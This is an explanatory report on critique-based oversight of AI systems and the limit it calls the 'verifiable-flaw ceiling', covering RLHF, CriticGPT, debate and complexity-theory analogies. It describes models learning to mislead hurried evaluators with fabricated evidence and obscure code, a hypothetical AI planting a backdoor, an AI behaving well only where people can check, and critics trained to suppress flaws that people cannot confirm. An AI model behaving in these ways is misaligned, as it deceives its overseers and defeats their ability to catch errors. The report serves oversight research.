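# The verifiable-flaw ceiling: why critiques help only with flaws people can confirm

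## How critiques help people evaluate AI outputs

Critique-based oversight is a way to supervise an AI system whose work people find hard to judge. A second model points out possible flaws in the system's output, and a person checks whether they are real before deciding how good the output is. The method seems to be limited by what people can confirm. A person can act with confidence on a reported flaw only after confirming that it exists, so an error beyond human understanding may get through even when the second model describes it correctly. Researchers have no settled name for this limit, which this report calls the "verifiable-flaw ceiling".

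The *policy* is the model whose outputs people judge. The *critic* is the model that points out flaws in those outputs, and it may be the same model as the policy. The *evaluator* is the person whose judgement decides the reward in training, or who decides whether to accept an output in ordinary use. In some experiments, a weaker model stands in for the person.

### Training from human feedback

Developers train the language models behind chatbots partly on human opinion, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who wanted to teach systems behaviour that people can recognise but cannot necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. People watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the clip they preferred. A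 second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices, and the policy learned by trial and error to produce whatever the reward model scored highly. If $r(a)$ is the total score for clip $a$, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip $a$ to clip $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the choices people made. For a chatbot, people compare written answers instead of clips.

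Human choices are the only evidence in this procedure. If a bad clip looks better than a good one, scoring the bad clip higher correctly fits the data, and the policy will learn to produce more clips like it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case from the same line of work, in which a robot claw was supposed to grasp objects while people watched from a single camera angle. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easy to judge, and people could see the error without any new expertise.

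Language models can go wrong in the same way without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each solution to a programming problem. After RLHF, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The models had learned to cherry-pick or fabricate evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but still passed the simple tests that evaluators tend to run.

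The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, so the numbers should not carry over directly to other settings. The mistakes that evaluators missed were also ones people could catch with more time, since people working without a time limit had settled the correct answers to the reading questions. Critiques are most likely to help with mistakes of this kind.

### Scalable oversight and recursive reward modelling

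*Scalable oversight* is the problem of getting useful feedback from people on tasks they find hard to evaluate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates two sources of difficulty. Evaluators make simple mistakes because they lack time, attention or care, and better procedures within RLHF could reduce these mistakes. But people may also judge a difficult task badly even with perfect information and plenty of time, which the survey classifies as a fundamental limitation. The problem has persisted as the methods have matured. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes current training as still often relying on feedback from humans or other models, which can be brittle or open to exploitation.

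In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, a method they called *recursive reward modelling*. Developers first train an agent $A_1$ on a task that people can evaluate unaided. At each later step $k$, the agent $A_{k-1}$ helps a person evaluate the work of a more capable agent $A_k$. Suppose $A_k$ writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing every novel would be slow and expensive, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the grammar and reports on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train the assistant by evaluating its work in turn. OpenAI tried something similar with book summaries. According to its *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found it much easier to evaluate a summary of a book when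 they had summaries of its chapters.

Recursive reward modelling can extend to harder tasks only if the assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. The assistance must also cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses some aspect of a novel, for example, training may push that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by the assistant grow into larger ones as the process is repeated, and later evidence has not settled how well the method works in practice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for supervising AI agents, says it is too early to rank recursive reward modelling against its main rivals for systems in production.

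A critic is about the simplest assistant one could build. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to read a question and an answer and point out a flaw in the answer. In one example, the question asks for the setting of a short story, and the answer gives a medieval kingdom. The critique says the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The story's last line names "Minecraft Steve", so a reader who missed this can confirm the critique by checking that line. People given such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people without them. OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) present in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It was trained with RLHF, using contractors' ratings of its critiques, mostly on code in which they themselves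 had deliberately inserted a bug. The paper describes critique as "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling.

### One critique cycle, from output to rating

In a short example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path and refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`.

**Output.** ChatGPT's answer converts the path into an absolute path, which starts from the root of the file system, and then checks only `absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir)`. The function allows access if the path begins with the characters `/safedir`. The code is short and looks sensible. An evaluator who tries `/safedir/notes.txt` and `/etc/passwd` will see it accept the first and reject the second, as the task requires.

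CriticGPT highlighted the line with the condition and described it as insecure because a user could get around it with a similarly named directory or a symlink, a file system entry that redirects to another location. It recommended `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method.

An evaluator can confirm the similar-name problem in a minute. The path `/safedir_private/salaries.txt` lies outside `/safedir` but starts with the same eight characters, so the function lets it through. An evaluator who distrusts the experiment can consult GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for a code-scanning tool. It describes the same fault in Java, where a prefix check without a closing slash allows access to neighbouring directories. Confirming the symlink problem requires more knowledge. A link inside `/safedir` can lead to a file elsewhere, and `os.path.abspath`, which ChatGPT's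 code uses to build the path, does not follow links. The path therefore looks safe even though the file is outside `/safedir`. Someone unfamiliar with this behaviour can still create such a link and see what happens.

The critique names two real flaws, but the one specific function it recommends, `commonpath`, repairs only one of them. `commonpath` compares whole directory names, which deals with `/safedir_private`. If a programmer applies it to the paths the code already computes, the symlink flaw remains. OpenStack's security guidance for programmers, *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal*, calls `realpath`, which follows symlinks, before `commonpath`. Someone who has confirmed both flaws therefore still needs to check the recommended fix.

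Suppose the evaluator is comparing this answer with a longer one that resolves links and compares directories properly. Without the critique, the evaluator could easily prefer the shorter answer, since both seem to work. After checking the critique, the evaluator prefers the longer one. That preference becomes training data for the reward model. Over many such comparisons, the reward model learns to score prefix checks lower, and the policy learns to write fewer of them.

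The last step depends on the evaluator accepting the critique. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors critiques pre-filled by CriticGPT, and found that the contractors often kept comments unchanged but also often deleted them. An evaluator who deletes a correct comment because they think it is baseless will probably rate the answer as they would have without it.

### Finding a flaw and confirming it

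Finding the flaw in the path check means suspecting, out of everything that could be wrong with the function, that a directory with a similar name would slip past it. Confirming the flaw means trying one path. Saunders and colleagues treat these as separate tasks with different inputs. Write $Q$ for the question, $A$ for the answer and $C$ for a critique. Then finding is

$$(Q, A) \to C$$

and confirming is

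$$(Q, A, C) \to \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}.$$

A person confirming a flaw starts with more information than someone looking for one, and has less to produce. Critique-based oversight has a model find flaws and a human confirm them, which makes sense only if confirming is easier. Saunders and colleagues call it a key assumption that evaluating the assistance is simpler than evaluating the original work, and give the example that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". They also built this assumption into their artificial tasks, choosing only ones in which critiques are easier to evaluate than answers. In one, the answer is the sum of two six-digit numbers and the critique names a wrong digit, which anyone can check with a little arithmetic. Success on such tasks is weak evidence about cases where the assumption fails.

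Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Ordinary RLHF already relies on this assumption, which compares judging an answer with writing one. Critiques also rely on a second assumption, that judging one claim about an answer is easier than judging the whole answer. Evidence for the first assumption does not necessarily support the second.

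Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. He points out that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, typically takes more than a thousand hours to write, while four reviews of it take perhaps twelve hours altogether. Yet review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, which is decent evidence that short reviews pick up something. But agreement doesn't show that the committees are right, because two committees with the same blind spot will agree about a paper whose flaw neither can see. Flaws of that kind are the ones at issue here.

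Leike himself gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. In a more worrying hypothetical case, a malicious AI system writes training code and plants a backdoor in the resulting model purely by manipulating the source of randomness. An evaluator who does not know this is possible will miss it. A critic could point out the trick, but the evaluator would still have to learn enough about the attack to tell whether it is present in the code.

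Even an easy check can go wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies people deciding whether to accept a model's answer, distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. With the path function, an evaluator might respond to the critique by testing `/etc/passwd`, see the function refuse it, and conclude that the code is safe, even though the test was too weak to expose the flaw. Another evaluator might choose the right test but mistype the path.

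McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs for CriticGPT's training partly because contractors might otherwise struggle to validate critiques that "make obscure claims". A contractor who has just inserted a bug knows what a correct critique of it should say. Outside training, nobody has inserted the bug deliberately, so evaluators have no known answer to check a critique against. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of CriticGPT that on an extremely complex task, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate the answer correctly.

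Leike's essay goes beyond code to consider a drug designed by a model that predicts biological processes in great detail but struggles to explain them to people. People could run trials, but the trials would not detect side effects that develop very slowly. Leike accepts that recursive reward modelling would not work well here unless there were enough safety margin to learn from what happens to real patients. If a critic correctly reported that the drug does serious harm after thirty years, the evaluator could not confirm the report or distinguish it from a false alarm, so it is unclear how much the critique would help.

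## The claim that critiques stop at flaws people can confirm

Take a single evaluator, with a fixed amount of time and a fixed set of tools and skills, and define three sets of real flaws in an output:

- $U$: the flaws the evaluator finds without help.
- $K$: the flaws the critic knows about and can put into words.
- $V$: the flaws the evaluator can confirm once somebody states them.

Everything in $U$ also belongs to $V$, since an evaluator who finds a flaw has recognised it as one. Without a critic, the evaluator acts on $U$. With a critic, the evaluator can act on $U \cup (K \cap V)$, so the critic adds

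$$(K \cap V) \setminus U,$$

which is the set of flaws that the critic can state and the evaluator can confirm, leaving out those the evaluator would have found anyway.

Suppose a long program has ten flaws. The evaluator finds three alone and could confirm seven, so the verifiable-flaw ceiling $V$ is those seven flaws. The critic can point out eight flaws, including the three the evaluator finds alone, and the evaluator could confirm six of the eight. The critic therefore raises the number of flaws found from three to six. A perfect critic, able to point out all ten, would raise it only to seven. The other three would still get through because the evaluator can't confirm them.

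Critiques can help with flaws that people don't yet know about. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Human labels could not teach a model to recognise vulnerable code, because people would label it as safe. But a critic might still point out the vulnerability if it could predict that a person could verify it. Such a flaw is in $V$ for many programmers, though it is not in $U$ for anyone.

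Leike, who is optimistic about using AI to help with evaluation, has described the same limit in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers. He numbers the steps of recursive reward modelling as levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks unaided, but can evaluate level-two tasks only with a level-one assistant. If AI systems did alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended) at level two, the research would have no flaws that people could confirm if someone pointed them out, but it could still have flaws outside $V$. Leike says one of the core difficulties is that people may not know whether a particular proposal is at level two. He also worries that an AI system could be better than people at recognising which tasks people can check, and behave well only on those.

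### Three ways for a flaw to get through

A critic can miss a flaw outside $U$ because it lacks the knowledge to find it, in which case the remedy is a more capable critic. For example, a critic that has never encountered symlinks will miss the symlink flaw in the path check.

The critic may also know about the flaw but be unable to put it into words. "Know" here means only that the flaw affects the model's behaviour, for instance by leading it to give flawed answers lower scores. People are often in this position too. Saunders and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a cat from a dog but hard to explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. They list "assuming articulable reasoning" among the limitations of their approach, since it offers no way to bring up a problem that the model cannot express. Their measurements suggest that models do have knowledge they cannot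 express. McAleese and colleagues raise a related difficulty with code. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted part of the answer, but a complex bug may be spread across many lines and be hard to locate or explain. They did not investigate such bugs.

Finally, the critic may state the flaw correctly but the evaluator may fail to confirm it, as with Leike's hypothetical drug, whose side effects take decades to appear. A more capable or articulate critic would help only if it also changed what the evaluator could check, perhaps by teaching them something.

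Only the failure to confirm a flaw concerns the ceiling itself. The other two failures keep critiques below it, and they are hard to tell apart because an evaluator who sees no critique cannot know whether the critic found nothing or could not describe what it found. A flaw that the critic states and the evaluator rejects leaves a record that someone could revisit later, though training can remove that record.

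### How training can silence a critic

Suppose a critic earns 1 point when the evaluator accepts a critique, loses $c$ points when the evaluator rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the evaluator accepts critiques of a certain flaw with probability $p$, the expected reward for raising it is

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$, the critic gains by raising flaws that evaluators accept more than half the time. A flaw that they accept 90% of the time is worth 0.8 points on average. One that they accept 20% of the time, because most of them cannot confirm it, costs 0.6 points. Training by trial and error will teach the critic to leave it out, and the unconfirmed flaw becomes an unflagged one. The critic needs no wish to deceive anyone for this to happen.

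Lowering the penalty helps only up to a point. With $c = 0.25$, the threshold falls to 20%, so the critic gains by raising more of the real flaws that evaluators find hard to confirm. But it also gains by inventing flaws that more than one in five evaluators believe, because the reward depends only on whether a claim is accepted, not on whether it is true.

Real training schemes are more complicated but create the same pressure. The contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques were told to favour ones that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. A contractor who mistakes a correct but obscure comment for an invented one will mark the critique down. Planted bugs offer some protection, but not when the critique points out a second, natural flaw in the same code and the contractor does not understand that flaw.

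Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people, and did not reward it for having its critiques accepted. They note that it was therefore unlikely to produce critiques that no human labeller would have written. Imitation, like a reward for acceptance, can lead a critic to leave out flaws that people can't confirm.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, uses the broader term *inaccessible information* for what people cannot get out of a model in this way. We can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not a claim about what she is thinking, even if the model relies on a detailed representation of her thoughts to make its predictions. He also distinguishes between whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct. A model that predicts the answer its trainer would most like to hear can do at least as well on every available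 check as a model that reports the information it has. Similarly, a critic that reports every flaw it detects will get no more reward than one that reports only the flaws evaluators will accept, and often less.

### The argument, premise by premise

The worry about critique-based training can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The policy's reward follows the evaluator's judgement.
2. A critique changes that judgement only if the evaluator confirms the flaw.
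3. Evaluators cannot confirm some serious flaws, even when a critic states them.
4. The policy will produce some of those flaws.

If all four are true, the policy will produce serious flaws that training does nothing to discourage.

In basic RLHF, reward follows the evaluator's judgement, but developers have other sources of evidence. They can run a program or carry out an experiment. Leike gives the example of chess, where people can see who won without understanding the winner's strategy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, adds that people can evaluate the process behind a piece of work as well as the work itself. They might study how a model behaves where its answers are easy to check, or examine its internal workings, and use the results to decide how far to trust it elsewhere. Carlsmith thinks such evidence becomes more important as direct evaluation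 gets weaker.

This weakens the argument considerably in some fields and very little in others. Tests can reveal that a program crashes, but a test of the drug would have to run for decades to be useful. Carlsmith also warns that a model deliberately hiding its aims could distort evidence about the process. The premise is most likely to hold for tasks with slow or unobservable results, where developers rely mostly on a person's opinion of the output.

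The premise that only confirmed flaws change the evaluator's judgement is false if taken literally. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, some people wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw and later judged the critiques that other people submitted. They considered only 71% of the critiques valid when the critics had a model's help, and 73% when the critics had no help. If those verdicts are roughly right, people regularly act on flaws that do not exist. Evaluators may also have good reason to act on a flaw they cannot confirm if the critic has usually been right before.

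A weaker version of the premise survives this objection. When evaluators cannot confirm a flaw, they cannot decide from the claim itself whether to act on it, so their judgement is only as good as their reasons for trusting the critic. Those reasons usually come from cases they could check. The argument therefore also has to assume that a critic's good record on confirmable flaws is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest, and nobody has established that in general.

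### Is evaluation easier than generation?

The most disputed of the four premises is that there are serious flaws people cannot confirm. The dispute is usually over the broader question of whether work is easier to evaluate than to produce.

Leike calls the view that evaluation is easier than production "a really general principle". Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play like the athletes, and shoppers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* he extends the principle to alignment research. If such research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person with a good idea could not convince anyone else of it, and everyone would have to arrive at it independently. Research does not work like that, so he concludes that evaluation must be easier.

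In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives similar examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but is quick to check. A team of engineers needs many years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but checking that the site works is quick.

These examples are less reassuring than they look, because some properties of a website are harder to check than others. A visitor can quickly see that photographs load and messages arrive, but not that the site stores passwords safely. A finished sudoku has no such hidden properties, because the rules of the puzzle cover everything that could be wrong with it.

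John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, takes the other side. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess at the belief that best explains why he and Christiano disagree about AI is that Christiano thinks solutions to problems are generally easy, in some sense, to verify. Wentworth doubts that they are, and says this one difference in belief leads to a huge difference in how the two see the world. If Christiano is right, Wentworth reasons, delegation is viable in some deep and general way, since people can hand over work they could not do themselves and check what they get back.

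A well-known result in computer science seems to support Wentworth. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as a single line that prints "hello", but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. Checking an example can therefore be impossible even when producing one is easy. A defender of delegation can reply that an employer can reject a program that is too tangled to check and ask for a simpler one. This works unless someone has designed the program to look simple and obviously correct when it is neither.

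Critiques are useful against that sort of trick. It may be very hard to establish that a large program has no vulnerability, because an attacker can hide one anywhere in it. But once someone has pointed to the vulnerable line and supplied an input that exploits it, other people can usually see the problem quickly. Much of the disagreement comes from using "verification" for both ruling out flaws and confirming a specific one. Wentworth's doubts about delegation are strongest where the employer needs to know that nothing important is wrong. Critique-based oversight requires less, namely that people can check a true claim about one specific flaw.

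Even if an evaluator confirms and repairs every flaw a critic raises, this doesn't show that none are left. When the critic stops raising flaws, the evaluator knows at most that the critic has found no others that it can state and expects the evaluator to accept.

Someone who believes that $V$ contains nearly all serious flaws can challenge doubters to produce a counterexample, such as a real software vulnerability that people cannot confirm even when given a correct explanation. Doubters can reply that people would rarely recognise such a counterexample, so the lack of examples proves little. But some flaws are harder to confirm than others, and if unconfirmable flaws were common, one would expect to find many others that took an hour to confirm, or ten hours, or a hundred. A person who claims to have found a software vulnerability can also settle the argument by breaking into a test system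 and showing everyone the result. The case for unconfirmable flaws is weakest in fields where such demonstrations are possible.

The premise is stronger in other cases. Carlsmith imagines a giant team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory, a highly mathematical area of physics. He thinks they would be poorly placed to do it, even if someone divided the job into many small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. Professional string theorists might be in the same position with superhuman research. This thought experiment shows that the premise is plausible, but not how many flaws it applies to. Carlsmith also thinks that work at the level of the best human experts would be substantially easier to evaluate than superhuman work, and that early efforts to automate alignment research need only expert-level work.

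He also separates fields by the kinds of evidence they offer. People have a fairly good record of evaluating research in physics or biology, where they can run experiments and check mathematics. Their record is worse in philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they can do little except think and argue, and disagreements last. Some alignment research belongs in this group. Leike similarly doubts that society has a good system for working out which economic policies are good. Saunders and colleagues describe how help with such questions could become circular. Evaluating a plan to solve climate change may require answers to difficult economic questions, and those answers may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

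Leike's argument about communication is weaker in these fields too. Researchers convince one another of mistaken ideas as well as correct ones, and they already disagree about which alignment research is good. Carlsmith points out that people evaluating a colleague's work often have evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to do it well. They may have much less such evidence about an AI system.

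### When training removes only the flaws people can see

The last premise is that the policy will produce serious flaws that evaluators cannot confirm. It might not produce many. A policy that learns to avoid confirmable bugs may do so by becoming more careful in general, which would make its other bugs rarer too, even if nobody could confirm them. Christiano's account of inaccessible information allows for something similar, since a model trained on questions people can check may also answer others correctly.

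Training could also have the opposite effect. Saunders and colleagues, in a passage they label "highly speculative", consider a policy that can produce good answers but cannot always explain what is wrong with worse ones. Training against critiques then fails to penalize those worse answers, and may lead to answers that only look good. The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that training on human approval can move a model toward such answers, though it involved confirmable errors and no critics.

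Critique-based training can improve a policy while raising the share of its remaining flaws that people can't confirm. Suppose that 10% of a policy's outputs have a confirmable flaw, another 2% have an unconfirmable one, and no output has both. Unconfirmable flaws then make up 2 out of every 12 flaws, or 17%. If training cuts confirmable flaws to 1% of outputs and leaves unconfirmable ones at 2%, the share of outputs with flaws falls from 12% to 3%, but unconfirmable flaws now make up 2 out of every 3, or 67%.

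The table adds three other possible results of the same training, in all of which confirmable flaws fall to 1%.

| Unconfirmable flaws | Outputs with a confirmable flaw | Outputs with an unconfirmable flaw | All flawed outputs | Unconfirmable share of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 12% | 17% |
| Fall in step | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 17% |
| Stay the same | 1% | 2% | 3% | 67% |
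| Double | 1% | 4% | 5% | 80% |
| Rise sixfold | 1% | 12% | 13% | 92% |

If unconfirmable flaws fall at the same rate as the others, the ceiling does little harm. If they stay the same or double, training still makes the policy more reliable overall, although further rounds of critique would have little left to remove. The policy ends up less reliable than it started only in the last row. However, if unconfirmable flaws were much more serious than the others, a doubling of them might outweigh all the progress on the rest.

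Even evaluators who used critiques to catch every confirmable flaw would see the same tenfold improvement in every case, with flaws falling from 10% of outputs to 1%. The true improvement is fourfold in the case where unconfirmable flaws stay at 2%, and there is none in the last row. Asking the same critic for more critiques would not help evaluators tell these cases apart. They would need a way to count flaws without confirming each one.

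## A critique as a certificate that a limited checker can verify

Complexity theorists, who classify problems by how much time or memory they take to solve, have long studied what a weak checker can learn from a powerful but untrusted problem-solver. Researchers on AI oversight borrow this setup, treating the evaluator as a program that must finish quickly and the model as a *prover* with unlimited computing power. The analogy makes precise the idea that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm, and it suggests how far critiques could in principle extend what a person can evaluate.

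### Solving a problem and checking a solution

"Quickly" here means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$. Methods that take $2^n$ steps soon become impractical as $n$ grows. For $n = 100$, $n^2$ is 10,000, while $2^n$ has 31 digits.

The class **P** contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. A question belongs to **NP** if every true "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, and nothing passes the check when the true answer is "no". A question belongs to **co-NP** if its "no" answers have certificates instead. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but not quick to find.

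The standard example is satisfiability. A formula combines variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Take

$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor c) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Suppose the policy answers that this formula has no satisfying assignment. A critic can refute the answer with one assignment: $a$ true, $b$ false, $c$ true. The evaluator goes through the three brackets, sees that each contains something true, and the matter is settled. A formula with 50 variables has about $10^{15}$ possible assignments, but checking the right one still takes a single pass through the formula.

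The opposite mistake is much harder to expose. If the policy wrongly answers that a formula can be satisfied, the critic has to show that every assignment fails, and nobody knows a form of short certificate that always does this. Developers can avoid this problem by making the policy write out the assignment. One of the artificial tasks used by Saunders and colleagues does this, and the critique names a bracket that the assignment leaves false. Whether people can confirm a flaw therefore depends partly on what form of answer the policy has to give.

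### Critiques and the polynomial hierarchy

Let $H(Q, A, C) = 1$ if the evaluator accepts critique $C$ of answer $A$ to question $Q$, and 0 otherwise. The claim that a given answer has a recognisable flaw is then

$$\exists C \; H(Q, A, C) = 1,$$

where $\exists$ means "there is". This is an NP-type claim, and the critique is its certificate. The claim that the answer has no recognisable flaw is a co-NP-type claim, because it concerns every possible critique. Developers want the policy to find an answer of that kind, so they are really asking whether

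$$\exists A \; \forall C \; H(Q, A, C) = 0,$$

where $\forall$ means "for every". Such questions belong to the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes in which each level adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". P is level 0, and NP and co-NP make up level 1. Saunders and colleagues point out that the standard hardest problem at the second level essentially asks for an answer with no recognisable critique.

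The formula also expresses the verifiable-flaw ceiling, because an answer counts as sound if the evaluator would reject every possible critique of it.

Saunders and colleagues use the hierarchy to compare training methods by what they ask of people.

| Training method | What people provide | What training encourages | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Example answers | Imitating those answers | 0 |
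| Iterative refinement | Edits to the model's answers | Answers that people cannot see how to improve | 0 |
| RLHF | Evaluations of answers | Answers in which people find no flaws | 1 |
| Two-step debate | Evaluations of critiques | Answers with no critique that people judge valid | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Evaluations of critiques, and of answers with a critic's help | Answers in which people find no flaws with a critic's help | 2 |

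Behavioural cloning and iterative refinement are at the lowest level because people have to produce the good answers themselves. In RLHF, people only have to recognise good answers. In two-step debate, they judge only the critique, and accept the answer if the critique fails. In recursive reward modelling, they judge the answer itself and can weigh several critiques before deciding. To reach the third level, developers would train another assistant to criticise the critiques.

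The levels describe what a method could achieve with unlimited computing power, and real models may not follow the ranking. When Saunders and colleagues tried a simple form of two-step debate on summaries, it picked out misleading answers less reliably than a model trained directly to recognise flawed ones.

### Claims that only a strategy can refute

Suppose the policy's answer is that White can force a win from a chess position with White to move. If this is false, Black has a defence, but it has to include a reply to every move White might make. With 30 legal moves for White at each turn, a defence lasting three moves has to cover 27,000 sequences of White's moves, and one lasting ten moves about 590 trillion. A critic that names one good move for Black refutes very little, because White might have played better earlier or may still have a winning reply.

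Some positions leave White so few options that the whole defence fits on a page. In general, though, nobody knows how to compress such a defence into something a limited checker could read. (Strictly speaking, complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, so the general statement is about chess-like games on larger and larger boards.)

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to settle claims of this kind. Two models argue for opposite answers, taking turns to make short statements, and a person decides who won. For the chess claim, one debater can play White and the other Black. The person needs to know only the rules, and if both sides play perfectly, White wins exactly when the original claim was true. The person can judge one game instead of the whole tree of possible games because each debater chooses the moves that best serve its own side.

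If $q$ is the question and $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the statements, the outcome of a debate with perfect play is

$$\exists x_0 \; \forall x_1 \; \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

A debate with a fixed number of statements $n$ corresponds to level $n$ of the hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches **PSPACE**, the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which debate with optimal play gives the right answer.

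Another of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the policy says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. It has to split its count, so it says four are in 1–8 and three are in 9–16. The critic knows that 9–16 contains only 11 and 13, so it challenges that half. The policy now puts one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16. The critic challenges 13–16, and the policy puts one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. After a final challenge, the policy has to name the prime in 15–16. It names 15, and the evaluator points out that 15 is 3 × 5.

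At each step the evaluator only had to check that two numbers added up, and at the end whether one number was prime. Four splits were enough for 16 numbers, and 100 splits would be enough for $2^{100}$ numbers, which is too many to check one by one.

The result depends on debaters playing optimally with unlimited computing power, which real models do not have. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They argue that, in theory, human supervision need not be what limits a system.

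### What splitting a claim cannot do

The theorem lets its user choose a judge to suit the problem. For the prime-counting debate, the judge must be able to test whether a number is prime. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers could follow all the additions but not settle the last step. Debate replaces a huge claim with a tiny one, which helps when the original flaw would take too long to check, but not when the evaluator can't judge the tiny claim either.

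Sometimes the evaluator lacks a fact that nobody can supply. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, which two debaters cannot usefully argue about if the coin is never revealed. Leike's hypothetical drug raises the same problem. Two models could narrow their disagreement to a single side effect, but the evaluator would still have to wait decades to see which was right.

In other cases the evaluator lacks a concept, like the online workers whom Carlsmith imagines judging string theory. Cutting a proof into smaller pieces may only give them more steps they do not understand. The certificate could include a lesson, which the formal definition allows as long as the certificate stays short enough. But the theory offers no estimate of how long the lesson would be or how likely the person is to follow it.

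"Short enough" is also a generous standard. Polynomial time only limits how fast the number of steps grows with the input size $n$, so a check that takes $n^{10}$ steps qualifies even though nobody could finish it for a large input. An evaluator with ten minutes can confirm far fewer flaws than the mathematical checker can.

Another difference is that a false claim in NP has, by definition, no certificate that passes the check, whereas people do accept critiques of flaws that don't exist. There may therefore be some $C$ with $H(Q, A, C) = 1$ even when the answer $A$ is perfect. A more powerful critic would be better at finding such a critique, so giving the prover unlimited power is harmless in the definition of NP but not when a person does the checking.

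### Human judgement as an oracle

Debate uses two provers, but the theorem IP = PSPACE seems to make the second one unnecessary. In an *interactive proof*, a checker asks a single untrusted prover a series of random questions. The theorem shows that such a prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true claim in PSPACE, while a prover defending a false claim will almost certainly be caught.

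The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 standing for true and 0 for false, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "not $x$" becomes $1 - x$. The checker then asks about values that have no meaning in the original problem, such as $x = 5$ and $y = 7$, where a prover that has lied will struggle to keep its answers consistent.

This requires a formula for every step, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. We can ask a person whether a paragraph is misleading, but we cannot ask what their verdict would be if one of its letters had the value 5. In complexity theory, an *oracle* answers questions without revealing how it works, and a result *relativizes* if it holds for every oracle. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Debate's PSPACE result does, because the judge can ask the oracle ordinary questions.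 However, debate assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth, and oversight matters most when we don't know whether any model can be trusted.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for methods that work with a single untrusted model. An earlier result shows that no method works for every computation involving an oracle. For example, if a conclusion depended on one human judgement out of a million, an evaluator who checked only a few would almost certainly miss the one that the model had falsified. They therefore studied *robust* computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They consider this condition natural because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much.

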